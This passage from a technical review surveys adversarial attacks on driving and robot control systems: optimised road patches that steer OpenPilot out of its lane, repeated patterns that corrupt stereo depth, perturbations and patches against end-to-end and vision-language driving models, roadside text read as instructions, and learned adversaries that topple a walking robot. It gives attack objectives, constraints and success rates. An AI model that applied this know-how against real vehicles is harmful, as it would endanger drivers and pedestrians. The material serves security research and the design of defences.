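This dependence on many frames also makes the patch harder to compute. If the patch bends the detected lane to the left, the car steers left, and its next frame shows the road from farther left and at a different angle. The images in which the patch must work therefore depend on the patch itself. Attacks on stop signs had averaged over views chosen in advance, which ignores this effect.

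Sato and colleagues started from a recording of an ordinary drive and recomputed the car's path in every round of the search:

$$\tau_t = C\big(X_t(P,S_t),\,S_t\big), \qquad S_{t+1} = M(S_t,\tau_t)$$

Here *P* is the patch, and *S<sub>t</sub>* is the car's position, heading and speed at frame *t*. *X<sub>t</sub>* is the image the camera would record from there, which the researchers made by shifting and rotating a bird's-eye view of the recorded frame. *C* is OpenPilot, which turns the image into a steering command τ<sub>t</sub>, and *M* is a simple model of how a car moves. After computing the whole path, they adjusted the patch using gradients from all the frames, then recomputed the path with the new patch.

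They could not follow the gradient of the steering command, because some of the controller's calculations have no usable gradient. Instead, they used the slope of OpenPilot's planned path ρ<sub>t</sub>, summed over points *d* along the path and over all frames:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{d\in D_t}\nabla\rho_t(d)$$

Increasing this sum bends the planned path left, and decreasing it bends the path right. Another term keeps the pattern faint.

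The patch looks like a dirty road repair. Its pattern can only lighten the road surface in shades of grey, must stay darker than the lane lines, and leaves those lines visible. At the default setting, it changed the surface by an average of about 3% of the full brightness range. The patch was large, at 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long.

### What happened to the car

Sato and colleagues tested different parts of the attack in four ways.

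| Test | Patch | Did the car's motion change what the camera saw? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cases from recorded drives | Added digitally | Yes, through the motion model | Left the lane in 97.5% to 100% of cases, after about 0.9 seconds on average |
| Paper road at 1:12 scale | Printed | No, the camera stood still | Steering command of 24.5° left, against 0.9° right without the patch |
| Driving simulator, two scenes | Added to the virtual road | Yes | Hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run |
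| Toyota Camry at 28 mph (45 km/h) | None, false lane outputs fed into OpenPilot | No, the false outputs were fixed in advance | Hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all 10 runs |

Testing on recorded drives is closer to closed-loop driving than counting frames is, but the researchers evaluated the patch with the same motion model they had used to design it. To check how much this mattered, they displaced the car at each control step. The attack still succeeded in at least 95% of cases when the car was on average a metre from its predicted position.

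Taking the feedback into account made a large difference. With a patch area 36 metres long, the full method succeeded in every case, while a patch optimised over random views of a single frame succeeded in 50%. At 12 metres, the rates were 66% and 0%. A solid white line drawn across the patch area, a stronger version of the Tencent stickers, succeeded in 54% of cases at 36 metres and 2.5% at 12 metres. That fits the Tencent result, because the stickers had worked at an intersection, where there were no real lane lines to compete with them.

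These were white-box attacks on one product, OpenPilot. Sato and colleagues attacked three versions of its network, which had quite different designs, and succeeded at least 90% of the time. Patches made for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average. The researchers had no access to other manufacturers' lane detectors.

The paper road shows that a printed patch can make a lane detector wrong, and the Camry runs show only what a real car does once that has happened. Nobody drove a full-size car over a printed patch, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge, so the physical evidence does not show whether the patch works when the camera is moving and each frame depends on the last.

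The simulator results suggest that later frames would not have brought the car back into its lane. The car started up to 95% of the way from the centre of the lane to the edge, and each time it first steered back towards the middle, so the controller could correct ordinary errors when its observations were accurate. Over the patch, however, each new frame contained more of the pattern, and the same controller steered the car out of the lane.

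The timing also weakens Tesla's reply. An average driver who notices the problem when the car starts to drift would react about 1.6 seconds after it has left the lane. Supervision would still prevent some crashes, because some drivers react faster and a car that leaves its lane may not crash right away. A suspicious driver could also take over before reaching the patch, but in a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% chose to take over before the attack took effect, even with the most visible version.

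Filtering the image did not help much either. Sato and colleagues tried five standard methods, including compression, blurring and added noise. At settings that did not impair normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

Some of this confusion can arise without an attacker. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) includes road repairs and tyre marks in its lane-detector tests, because some real repairs look like lane markings.

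### Would another sensor help?

None of the Camry's other safety functions prevented a collision. Its lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane detector as the steering. The forward-collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never activated, perhaps because Toyota had designed it to brake only when a collision is almost certain.

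Sato and colleagues discuss two such sources, LiDAR and detailed maps. LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, can detect lane markings from how they reflect light. A detailed map can show where the lane should be. At the time, cars with lane centring generally had neither. Maps also differ from what cameras detect when there is no attack, for example because the car's estimated position is wrong, so a system that reacts to every mismatch would raise many false alarms. The Tencent researchers had similarly suggested that a car that recognised the oncoming lane could have ignored the line leading into it.

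Additional sensors have weaknesses of their own. Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* reports that researchers at UC Irvine and Keio University made LiDAR units detect objects that were not there. This worked only on first-generation units, because newer ones vary the timing of their pulses. However, the researchers used another laser device to hide five real cars from a newer unit. FICS (2026), a security institute at the University of Florida, reports that thermal cameras, which some robots and drones use at night or in fog, may also be much less reliable than assumed.

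A second type of sensor makes an attack harder. Paint that misleads a camera does not necessarily mislead a lidar, and an attacker who uses a different trick for each has to make the false readings agree. The defence is incomplete, because researchers have also designed objects to fool both sensors at once. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) cites one such attack, *Invisible for Both Camera and Lidar*.

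### Repeated patterns and stereo cameras

A second camera is a cheaper addition. A network that estimates distance from one image has to rely on how things look, and Zheng (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, caused errors of more than 10 metres with optimised textures printed on model cars. Two cameras side by side can calculate distance from geometry instead. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, a point appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and this difference, called the disparity *d*, determines the distance *z*:

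$$z = \frac{b f}{d}$$

Here *b* is the distance between the cameras and *f* is their focal length in pixels. The difficult part is finding the same point in both images. A stereo system compares small areas of the two images and picks the disparity with the lowest mismatch *C*. If a pattern repeats every *s* pixels, several disparities fit almost equally well, as *DepthVanish* (2025) sets out:

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,\,d+ns), \qquad n = \pm1, \pm2, \dots$$

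The effect on distance follows from the two formulas. Suppose stripes on a flat surface facing the cameras are *p* metres apart, so that *s* = *pf*/*z*. If the system matches each stripe with one *n* places away, the distance it reports is:

$$z' = z\,\frac{b}{b+np}$$

If two cameras are 0.3 metres apart, a common spacing in cars, and a surface 10 metres away has stripes 0.1 metres apart, a match that is off by one stripe can make the surface appear 7.5 or 15 metres away, depending on the direction of the error.

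A team led by Sara Rampazzi tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks for this weakness and found it in all of them. The University of Florida's announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026), describes a driving test in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The announcement gives no distances or error sizes and does not name the systems. The team was due to present the full study at a computer security conference in November.

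The patterns it describes are merely repetitive. Rampazzi stresses that the same error can occur naturally, for instance with the evenly spaced bars of a fence. In *Wrong depth estimation cased by repetitive patterns*, a post on a camera maker's support forum, robot builders report that their robots' stereo cameras judged the grilles of a fridge and a door to be much closer than they were. No attacker was involved, so these failures are not adversarial perturbations. The projected checkerboard is harder to classify, since the researchers chose it to cause an error, but apparently did so from their knowledge of stereo matching and not by searching for the most harmful pattern.

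Simple repetition does not always work. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a plain repeated pattern was 7 metres away and was estimated to be at 7.1 metres. *DepthVanish* therefore optimises the pattern's structure, including its gaps, which makes its patch adversarial in the strict sense. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also searches for an effective patch, but over kinds of pattern instead of individual pixels. The Florida announcement reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.1-metre result without knowing the systems and patterns involved. Placement or the matching method could explain the difference.

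Clearer evidence shows that false stereo matches can make a machine fail at its task. Zhou, Yan and colleagues shone light at stereo cameras so that each recorded a false bright spot, which the system matched as if it were a real object. The attack repeatedly made a commercial drone stop suddenly or drift. Kawaoka, Ebine and Mori (2024), in *Evaluation of the effect of optical illusion images on drone collision avoidance*, found that pictures resembling trick art also mislead stereo cameras, and that in a simulator the resulting errors can make a drone hit an obstacle.

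Conventional, untrained algorithms share this weakness with neural networks, which suggests that it is partly a property of the matching problem and gives a reason to doubt that more varied training data alone would remove it. Rampazzi's team changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid picking a wrong distance, and modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. Rampazzi contrasts this approach with "just adding more data". The team tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the announcement does not give their success rates.

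Driving closer may not correct the error. The ratio of estimated to true distance, *z′*/*z*, does not depend on *z*, so if the system keeps making the same wrong match, the surface appears 25% too close at both 10 metres and 4 metres. The error in metres shrinks, but the system can't detect it from the approach alone. A real system might instead switch between matches, which would make the obstacle seem to jump.

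An attacker can also make the error grow as the car approaches. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern that looks different from different angles. In its main example, the estimated position of the camouflaged object was off by 0.31 metres, then 0.63, then 0.91 as the viewing angle changed. The car's software treated the growing error as movement towards the car's path and braked hard. An error in a single frame might have looked like noise, but this one was consistent across frames.

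## End-to-end driving models in closed-loop tests

A lane detector gives its estimate to other software, which plans the path and steers. An end-to-end driving model replaces most of that software with a neural network trained to turn camera images and other sensor readings into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking. An attacker therefore has to change the driving itself, rather than a separate estimate of a lane line or distance, and researchers have to let the model drive to find out whether the attack works.

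### How the models work and how researchers test them

The simplest end-to-end models take a camera image and output a steering angle. Their designers record people driving and train the models to copy them. Other models also take the car's speed and a route command, such as "turn left at the intersection". Transfuser, a more advanced model, condenses LiDAR readings and images from three cameras into 512 numbers. A second network uses these numbers to predict waypoints, the positions the car should reach next. A controller then converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands.

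In an open-loop test, researchers feed the model a recorded drive and compare its outputs with what the human driver did. This takes few resources, but the car in the recording stays on the human's path whatever the model outputs, so the average error poorly predicts where the car would end up. In the linear model of error build-up with *a* = 0.95, a constant error causes 40 times as much deviation as an alternating error of the same size, yet both have the same average error in an open-loop test. Recordings of good driving also rarely include a badly placed car, so researchers can't use them to tell whether the model would recover.

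Closed-loop tests avoid these problems but give noisier results. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *AD2* that a slight change in one steering command alters what surrounding traffic does next, so two drives on the same route can turn out quite differently.

### Billboards and painted lines

In *Adversarial Control of Neural Network Policies*, Lux, Bixler and Shea-Blymyer (2017) trained a nine-layer steering network to drive around a simulated track, then searched for a billboard-like image that would make it turn. Images shown at a fixed size and angle produced steering commands beyond the allowed range. The researchers then averaged the steering over 100 random changes of size, rotation and perspective, as in the expectation over transformation method.

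This search found no images that worked with realistic backgrounds. With a plain background, the best images caused some sharp turns, mostly when they filled much of the view, but the most common steering angle was still zero. This failure is poor evidence that the network was robust, because the search was weak. It used no gradients, and its final images still looked like the random noise it had started from.

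In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on roads in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and had an end-to-end model drive over them. The lines are easy to see but resemble skid marks, and they would confuse few human drivers. An earlier version of the study, *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), found that one or two plain lines can be enough to mislead a model in certain situations.

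Their main target was a network that copies human driving. The attacker needs no access to its weights but must be able to run it in the simulator about 1,000 times. The first 400 drives used random line patterns. For the other 600, a method called Bayesian optimisation fitted a statistical model to the results so far and chose the pattern δ with the greatest expected improvement over the best score yet, *y*<sub>max</sub>:

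$$u(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, f(\delta) - y_{\max})\big]$$

Random lines caused some failures, but the search found harmful patterns much faster once it stopped choosing them at random. The random drives serve as a control, and the comparison shows that the choice of pattern mattered.

The result also depended on the definition of the score *f*. Boloor and colleagues compared three: the sum of the steering angles θ, the distance between the attacked and normal paths, and the total absolute change in steering:

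$$f_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i \theta_i \qquad\qquad f_{\text{abs}} = \sum_i \big|\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{normal}}\big|$$

The table shows how often the car failed in the 600 drives chosen by the search.

| Score the search maximised | Left turn, entered opposite lane | Straight road, entered opposite lane | Right turn, entered opposite lane | Right turn, collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8% | 1% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
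| Distance from normal path | 35.4% | 76.2% | 40.2% | 24.0% |
| Absolute change in steering | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% | 95.2% |

The sum of steering angles did worst on the straight road because the network steered back after the lines had pushed the car aside, and the two movements cancelled in the total. A drive that had crossed into the opposite lane could therefore have nearly the same sum as a normal one. Boloor and colleagues attribute the recovery to training in which the car started from randomly displaced positions, though this training did not prevent the initial deviation.

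Right turns were the easiest to attack. The network steered sharply left, and an analysis of the image features it responded to suggested that it was partly confusing the painted lines with the kerb or barrier usually present in left turns. The straight road was the hardest to attack, with collisions in at most 7.5% of drives.

Controlling where the car went was much harder. In a "hijacking" test at intersections, an attack counted as successful only if the car took the attacker's route without any collision or traffic violation. Success rates ranged from 0%, for turning a car left when it should have gone straight, to 25.9%, for sending it straight when it should have turned right.

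### Blur, interference and ghost objects

Seven years later, Sahu and colleagues tested two more capable CARLA agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. Both combine cameras with LiDAR. Interfuser also has a safety controller, which limits its actions using the network's estimates of nearby objects and traffic rules. The researchers disturbed only the cameras, in three ways:

- Poltergeist uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. The researchers imitated it by blurring the images.
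- Electromagnetic signal injection disturbs the camera's circuits and leaves coloured strips across the picture. They simulated this at three levels of severity.
- "Steal Now, Attack Later" changes each pixel by at most 4 or 8 brightness levels so that an object detector reports many objects that aren't there.

None of these attacks requires access to the driving model or the ability to query it. The sound and signal attacks would need equipment that can reach the car's camera, and the ghost-object attack needs a way to alter the image data. Only the ghost objects are adversarial perturbations in the strict sense, and they were designed to fool an object detector, then used against the driving model.

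Each agent drove a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic, receiving images 20 times a second. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed, *R*, by a penalty for every violation:

$$DS = R \times \prod_j p_j$$

The factor *p* is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits five vehicles and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6⁵ × 0.7, or about 5.4. Transfuser got this score in one of the attacked drives.

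Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. Interfuser committed no violations but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The table shows the scores when the researchers altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame.

| Attack | Transfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
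| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, 4 levels | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, 8 levels | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Constant blur had the clearest effect. Transfuser had 11 collisions, and Interfuser got stuck after 9% of the route. Scores rose steadily as the blur became less frequent, as one would expect if the blur was lowering them.

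The other rows are less consistent. Transfuser did worse when the weaker ghost-object attack affected every fourth frame than when it affected every frame, and Interfuser scored higher under some interference than with clean images. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion happens to cover something important. Chance is another likely explanation, because they report only one drive for each setting and a single collision with a vehicle reduces the score by 40%.

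The results still suggest that the attacks caused violations. The agent had a collision or ran a red light in 29 of the 36 attacked drives, while neither clean drive had any violation. If the attacks made no difference, both clean drives would be free of violations about one time in 20. But no test used random noise of the same size as the ghost-object perturbations, so it is unclear whether the careful design of those patterns mattered. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to the safety controller.

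They also built AD², a detector for such attacks. It checks whether the three cameras' overlapping views agree and whether two consecutive moments look similar, then labels the images as clean or as one of the three attacks. On 4,450 test samples from a different route, it made no errors, while the best rival was 98.1% accurate. It is small, with 1.1 million parameters, and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

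The detector achieved this perfect score on the same three types of attack it had seen in training. A general anomaly detector that had not been trained on the attacks detected the blur every time but none of the ghost objects. The test set is also small for a system that runs continuously. Zero false alarms in 1,780 clean samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, which at 20 frames a second would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds. Sahu and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the detector, and they left the car's response to an alarm for future work.

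### Planners that choose a path from a list

Many recent planners score a fixed list of candidate paths based on the camera images and follow the one with the highest score. A small change in the scores can make these planners switch to a completely different path. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such planners, DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS.

Suppose the chosen path leads a dangerous one by a margin *m*, and a change Δ*Z* in the network's internal features can move any score by at most *L*‖Δ*Z*‖. The attacker can lower one score and raise the other, so a switch is possible only if

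$$2L\,\lVert\Delta Z\rVert \ge m$$

The inequality shows only that changes smaller than this threshold cannot cause a switch. Bouzidi and colleagues present the threshold as enough to cause one, but that does not follow, so the evidence of weakness has to come from their experiments.

As with the DQN game policies, picking the highest score gives no useful gradient, so to compute the attack they replaced the chosen path with an average of all the candidates τ<sup>(v)</sup>, weighted by their scores ℓ<sub>v</sub>:

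$$\hat\tau_\beta = \sum_v \frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \ell_j}}\;\tau^{(v)}$$

The larger β is, the closer this average comes to the path the planner would pick. The attack, DERAIL, pushes the average path towards driving straight ahead regardless of obstacles, drifting sideways and changing speed abruptly. It needs full access to the model, takes 20 gradient steps and changes each pixel of the front camera image by at most 8 brightness levels.

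| Planner | Candidate paths | Score without attack | Score with attack | Collisions without attack | Collisions with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 11.3% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 9.5% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 7.9% | 25.8% |

The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, progress and comfort. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also learn to predict whether each candidate path would lead to a collision or leave the road, but these predictions rely on the same altered images. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore recommend a separate geometric check of the chosen path. This check would need a reliable way to locate obstacles.

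The comparisons also show that a large change inside a network need not affect the driving. One rival attack with the same budget maximized the change in the features that the network extracts from the image, yet DiffusionDrive's score stayed at 0.92. The more harmful attack worked by choosing a direction of change that leads to a bad path, so measuring the amount of internal disruption would not have distinguished the two.

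Bouzidi and colleagues call their evaluation closed-loop. A simulator moves the car along the planned path and checks for collisions, but the planner receives only recorded images, never new ones from the car's changed position. A "collision" therefore means the car would crash if it followed the plan without correction. A real car would replan several times on the way, which could correct the mistake or, if the attack continued, repeat it.

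The patch tests did include a random control. Each patch was a pattern digitally placed on a nearby vehicle in the recorded images, covering half the height and half the width of the vehicle's outline. An optimised pattern raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, while a random pattern raised it to 2.2%. For the three GTRS planners, random patterns left collision rates almost unchanged, and optimised ones raised them by 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points.

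The pixel attack's 100% "attack success rate" is much less informative than the collision figures, because this rate counts any drop in the score, however small. Even the random patterns succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases by this measure.

DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners process images at different resolutions with different networks, and the attacks barely transferred between them. The attacks transferred partially among the GTRS planners. An attacker without the target model or a similar one would therefore probably achieve little with this method.

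UniAD and VAD, two widely studied planners, calculate their path more directly. According to Bouzidi and colleagues, earlier attacks on such planners mostly measured perception errors, such as missed objects. *UniAda* (2026) instead attacks steering and acceleration in three other end-to-end models. It applies the same barely visible perturbation to every image and increases steering error, which is only a model-level measure, by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than its closest competitor.

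Sahu and colleagues cite *Adversarial Driving* (2023), which found in closed-loop tests that white-box perturbations were better than random noise at pushing a simulated car out of its lane. The model was simple, though, and there was no traffic.

### Vision-language driving models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which can describe a scene and explain its decisions in words. This gives an attacker another way in. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, asked GPT-4o to write a plausible but false account of a scene, such as one that ends in a wrong driving decision. They then altered the image until CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, rated it as similar to the false account:

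$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = 1 - \cos\big(E_v(x+\delta),\,E_t(\hat y)\big)$$

Here *E<sub>v</sub>* and *E<sub>t</sub>* are CLIP's representations of the image and the text, and *ŷ* is the false account. Two other terms reverse CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe and move the altered image away from the original. The attacker doesn't need to see or query the driving model.

In closed-loop CARLA tests, the attack lowered the driving score of LMDrive, a vision-language driving agent, from 49.3 to 40.0, averaged over three runs. The perturbation budget was large, at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 brightness levels, but the attack altered the images only once every 50 frames. The tests had no random-noise control, but standard gradient attacks transferred from another model lowered the score only to between 45.5 and 47.5, so the size of the perturbation probably doesn't explain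 the whole drop.

The same study shows that open-loop tests can rank attacks wrongly. An older attack, AnyAttack, was the strongest rival when the models answered questions about recorded scenes, lowering their scores by 13% on average. In closed loop, it lowered LMDrive's driving score by only 5%, while SGA, which had done much less damage in the question-answering tests, lowered it by 13%. The exact order in closed loop is uncertain because the two tests used different models and there were only three runs.

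Wang and colleagues also tested printed patches on two small robot cars, which followed a model road using a vision-language model called Dolphins. They put the patches on a stop sign and on another robot that served as an obstacle. The cars completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches, and 2 of 18 with patches. The researchers did not test patches with random patterns, so some of the failures may be due to the unfamiliar stickers rather than their optimized patterns. The cars also relied on general prompts instead of training for the task, and they failed more than a quarter of the runs even without patches.

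Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, put patches on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard in the CARLA simulator. They tested three vision-language driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They optimized each patch by trying pairs of opposite random changes and repeatedly adjusting it in the directions that brought the model's answer closer to a dangerous one. This took about 6,000 queries per patch and did not require access to the model's weights.

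In 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with a patch in view, the models gave the attacker's chosen advice, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing or turning into a concrete barrier. Without a patch, they gave unsafe advice in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. The errors lasted for six to eight consecutive frames, sampled half a second apart, so a vote over a few frames would not have removed them.

The models also often failed to mention the pedestrian, but this does not explain all of the dangerous advice. LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames and gave the dangerous advice in 68%, so it must have done both in some frames. The researchers describe the experiments as closed-loop, but they report only the models' advice, not crashes or driving scores. They also did not compare the patches with random patterns or ordinary advertisements.

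The tests in *PhysPatch* (2025) are further from real driving because they use single frames from 1,000 driving scenes and general-purpose models instead of ones built for driving. The patches cover about 1% of the image.

None of these studies tested a deployed robotaxi. The physical tests used the two small robot cars, and the rest used simulators and recorded images. Robotaxis may have other sensors, maps and safety checks that these models lack, so the results don't establish whether the same attacks would cause a robotaxi to crash.

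### Hostile drivers and written instructions

Other road users can also make an end-to-end model fail without any adversarial change to its images. *Challenger* (2025) describes a case in which UniAD kept going when another car suddenly cut in from the left, apparently because such manoeuvres were rare in its training data. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), Geng, Du and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD in closed loop against a hostile vehicle. They recorded the model's path in normal driving, then replayed the scene with another vehicle on a smooth, realistic path that was likely to cause an early collision. Both models' scores fell sharply. The hostile vehicle is closer to the adversarial opponents that Gleave and colleagues trained for simulated robots than to a perturbed image. The model may detect the other car correctly and still respond badly, and even a perfect driver might not avoid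 every such collision.

Readable text poses a different threat, specific to models that process language. A vision-language model might read the words on a roadside placard and treat them as an instruction. The attacker would not have to search for an adversarial pattern, because the ordinary meaning of the words would be enough. Making the model less sensitive to pixel changes would not help, since it would still read the words correctly. It would have to learn which text to follow, such as a road sign, and which to ignore.

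## A four-legged robot trained under wide randomisation

Walking robots allow a more direct test of whether broad training makes a policy stable, because designers who use domain randomisation choose the training distribution. Shi and colleagues tested two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms.

The first policy is deliberately simple. It walks without seeing the terrain and receives 48 numbers describing the speed command, the body's tilt and motion, and the joints. The second, the Miki policy, helped the CERBERUS team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held in real underground environments. It receives 341 numbers, including 208 terrain heights, and has a memory. Its designers trained it for caves and snowy mountains, and it has rarely failed in the field. Takahiro Miki, after whom the policy is named, also worked on the attack.

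### How the attacker learns

The attacker is a second neural network, trained by reinforcement learning like the learned adversaries used against simulated bodies. It receives the same observations as the walking policy and chooses a new disturbance every 0.02 seconds. Its objective is:

$$\max_{\theta_{adv}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big(-\mathbb{1}_{alive}+r_t^{aux}\big)\Big]\;-\;\lambda\prod_i\lVert\theta_{adv}^{i}\rVert_\infty$$

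The term 𝟙<sub>alive</sub> costs the attacker one point for every step in which the robot has not failed, so a quick fall is best. Because falls are rare at first, the auxiliary reward gives the attacker credit for getting close to one:

$$r_t^{aux} = c_1\, g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + c_3\sum_j \max\Big(0,\;\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{lim,j}}-1\Big)$$

Here *g<sub>z</sub>* is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as it tips over, ω<sub>x</sub> and ω<sub>y</sub> measure how fast the body is rocking, and the last term counts any joint torque τ<sub>j</sub> above its limit. Training converged after 240 iterations with all these terms. It took 650 iterations without the tilt and rocking terms, and 720 without the torque term.

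The theory of learned adversaries uses a simpler reward, the negative of the policy's own reward. When Shi and colleagues tried this, the attacker made the robot walk badly but never made it fall. A fall ends the episode with a reward of zero, while a robot that keeps walking badly collects penalties, so the attacker got a higher reward by keeping it upright. An attack that lowers a walking robot's reward therefore doesn't necessarily make it fall. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) does use the negative reward against a simulated ANYmal.

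The last term of the objective keeps the attack smooth. Without it, the attacker learned to switch abruptly between the largest allowed values in either direction, which real sensor errors rarely do. The penalty is calculated by measuring the size of the weights in each layer θ<sup>i</sup><sub>adv</sub> of the attacker's network and multiplying the results. For this type of network, the product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit change in the input. A small constant prevents the attacker from responding to a slight movement of the robot with a sudden jump in the disturbance.

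### Pushes on the simple policy

In the first experiment, the simulated robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The attacker could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms, along each horizontal axis.

The four standard tests used the same limits and never made this robot fall. They were a constant push in a random direction, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in changing random directions, and impacts lasting 0.2 seconds. After 1,000 trials without a fall, an engineer could reasonably conclude that such pushes cause a fall less than 0.3% of the time, yet the learned attacker made the robot fall every time.

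Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make the robot fall. After learning to use a joystick, each had five minutes to try. They could apply the same pushes and change the robot's sideways and turning speed commands. Only three succeeded, and their attacks took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained an attacker that couldn't observe the joints and could change its output only five times a second. It took 1.38 seconds and caused more violent falls.

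The volunteers had far less practice than a network trained on many simulated falls, so their results mainly show how hard the weakness is to find by hand. The simple policy's falls show that random tests can miss a weakness. But that policy was trained without random pushes, so its falls are not evidence against domain randomisation.

### The field-proven controller

The Miki policy is much harder to attack. Shi and colleagues considered three ways to disturb it: changing the speed commands, adding an error of up to 3 degrees to the estimated orientation, and applying small forces to the feet. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so moving the orientation error from +3 to -3 degrees took at least 0.4 seconds.

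The researchers could alter the real robot's commands and orientation estimate, but could not accurately reproduce the forces on its feet. They trained an attacker that used only commands and orientation errors, then ran the same test in simulation and with the real robot on a flat floor. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the simulated robot fell. The real robot lost its balance in a similar way, and the researchers stopped the test before it hit the ground to avoid damage. When they scaled the orientation errors down to at most 2 degrees, the attack failed in simulation and on the real robot.

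The paper doesn't report how many times the test was repeated on the real robot. It also describes the 2-degree attack as a rescaled version of the original, so an attacker trained for the 2-degree limit might have succeeded. The threshold between 2 and 3 degrees therefore applies to this attack and is not a proven safety margin.

To find out which disturbances mattered, they trained separate attackers for every combination:

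| What the attacker could change | Did the robot fall in simulation? |
|---|---|
| Speed commands only | No |
| Orientation estimate only | No |
| Forces on the feet only | No |
| Any two of these | Yes |
| All three | Yes |

A plausible reason is that the disturbances add up. If the orientation estimate shows a lean to the left when the body is level, the policy pushes the body to the right. A simultaneous command to move sideways can add to that motion until the legs can't catch up. Testing each disturbance separately would have missed this failure.

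The attacker also learned to use the terrain. In simulation, when it could observe the ground, it first turned the robot into a vulnerable position at the edge of some stairs, then made it fall. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first. Attackers trained with other rewards made the robot's body hit one of its front legs or pushed a knee motor past its torque limit.

### Fragile or nearly stable?

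The main argument that the policy is fragile is that the attack brought down a competition-winning controller with orientation errors no larger than those the robot already encounters. Natural errors reach almost 3 degrees even on a flat indoor floor and tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground. Users also change speed commands all the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such a failure in normal operation is "non-negligible".

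The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. They show that an error of the right size can occur, but not how often it coincides with harmful commands and changes direction at the right moments. The policy's good record in the field suggests that this combination is uncommon.

The Miki policy could also be called nearly stable. It withstood attacks through any single channel, and the combined attack needed errors about as large as the largest natural ones. By that standard, it is much more stable than ordinary image classifiers, some of which fail when every pixel changes by a single brightness step, which nobody would notice.

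The number of inputs helps explain the difference. In the toy model, the attacker's advantage over random noise equals the square root of the number of inputs, so it is 388 for a small colour image. An attacker who controls three orientation angles and three speed commands sets only six numbers at a time, for an advantage of about 2.4. Over one second, the attacker sets 300 numbers, which raises the advantage to about 17, though the limit on how fast they can change reduces it. Most of the attacker's power against a walking robot therefore comes from choosing how the inputs change over time.

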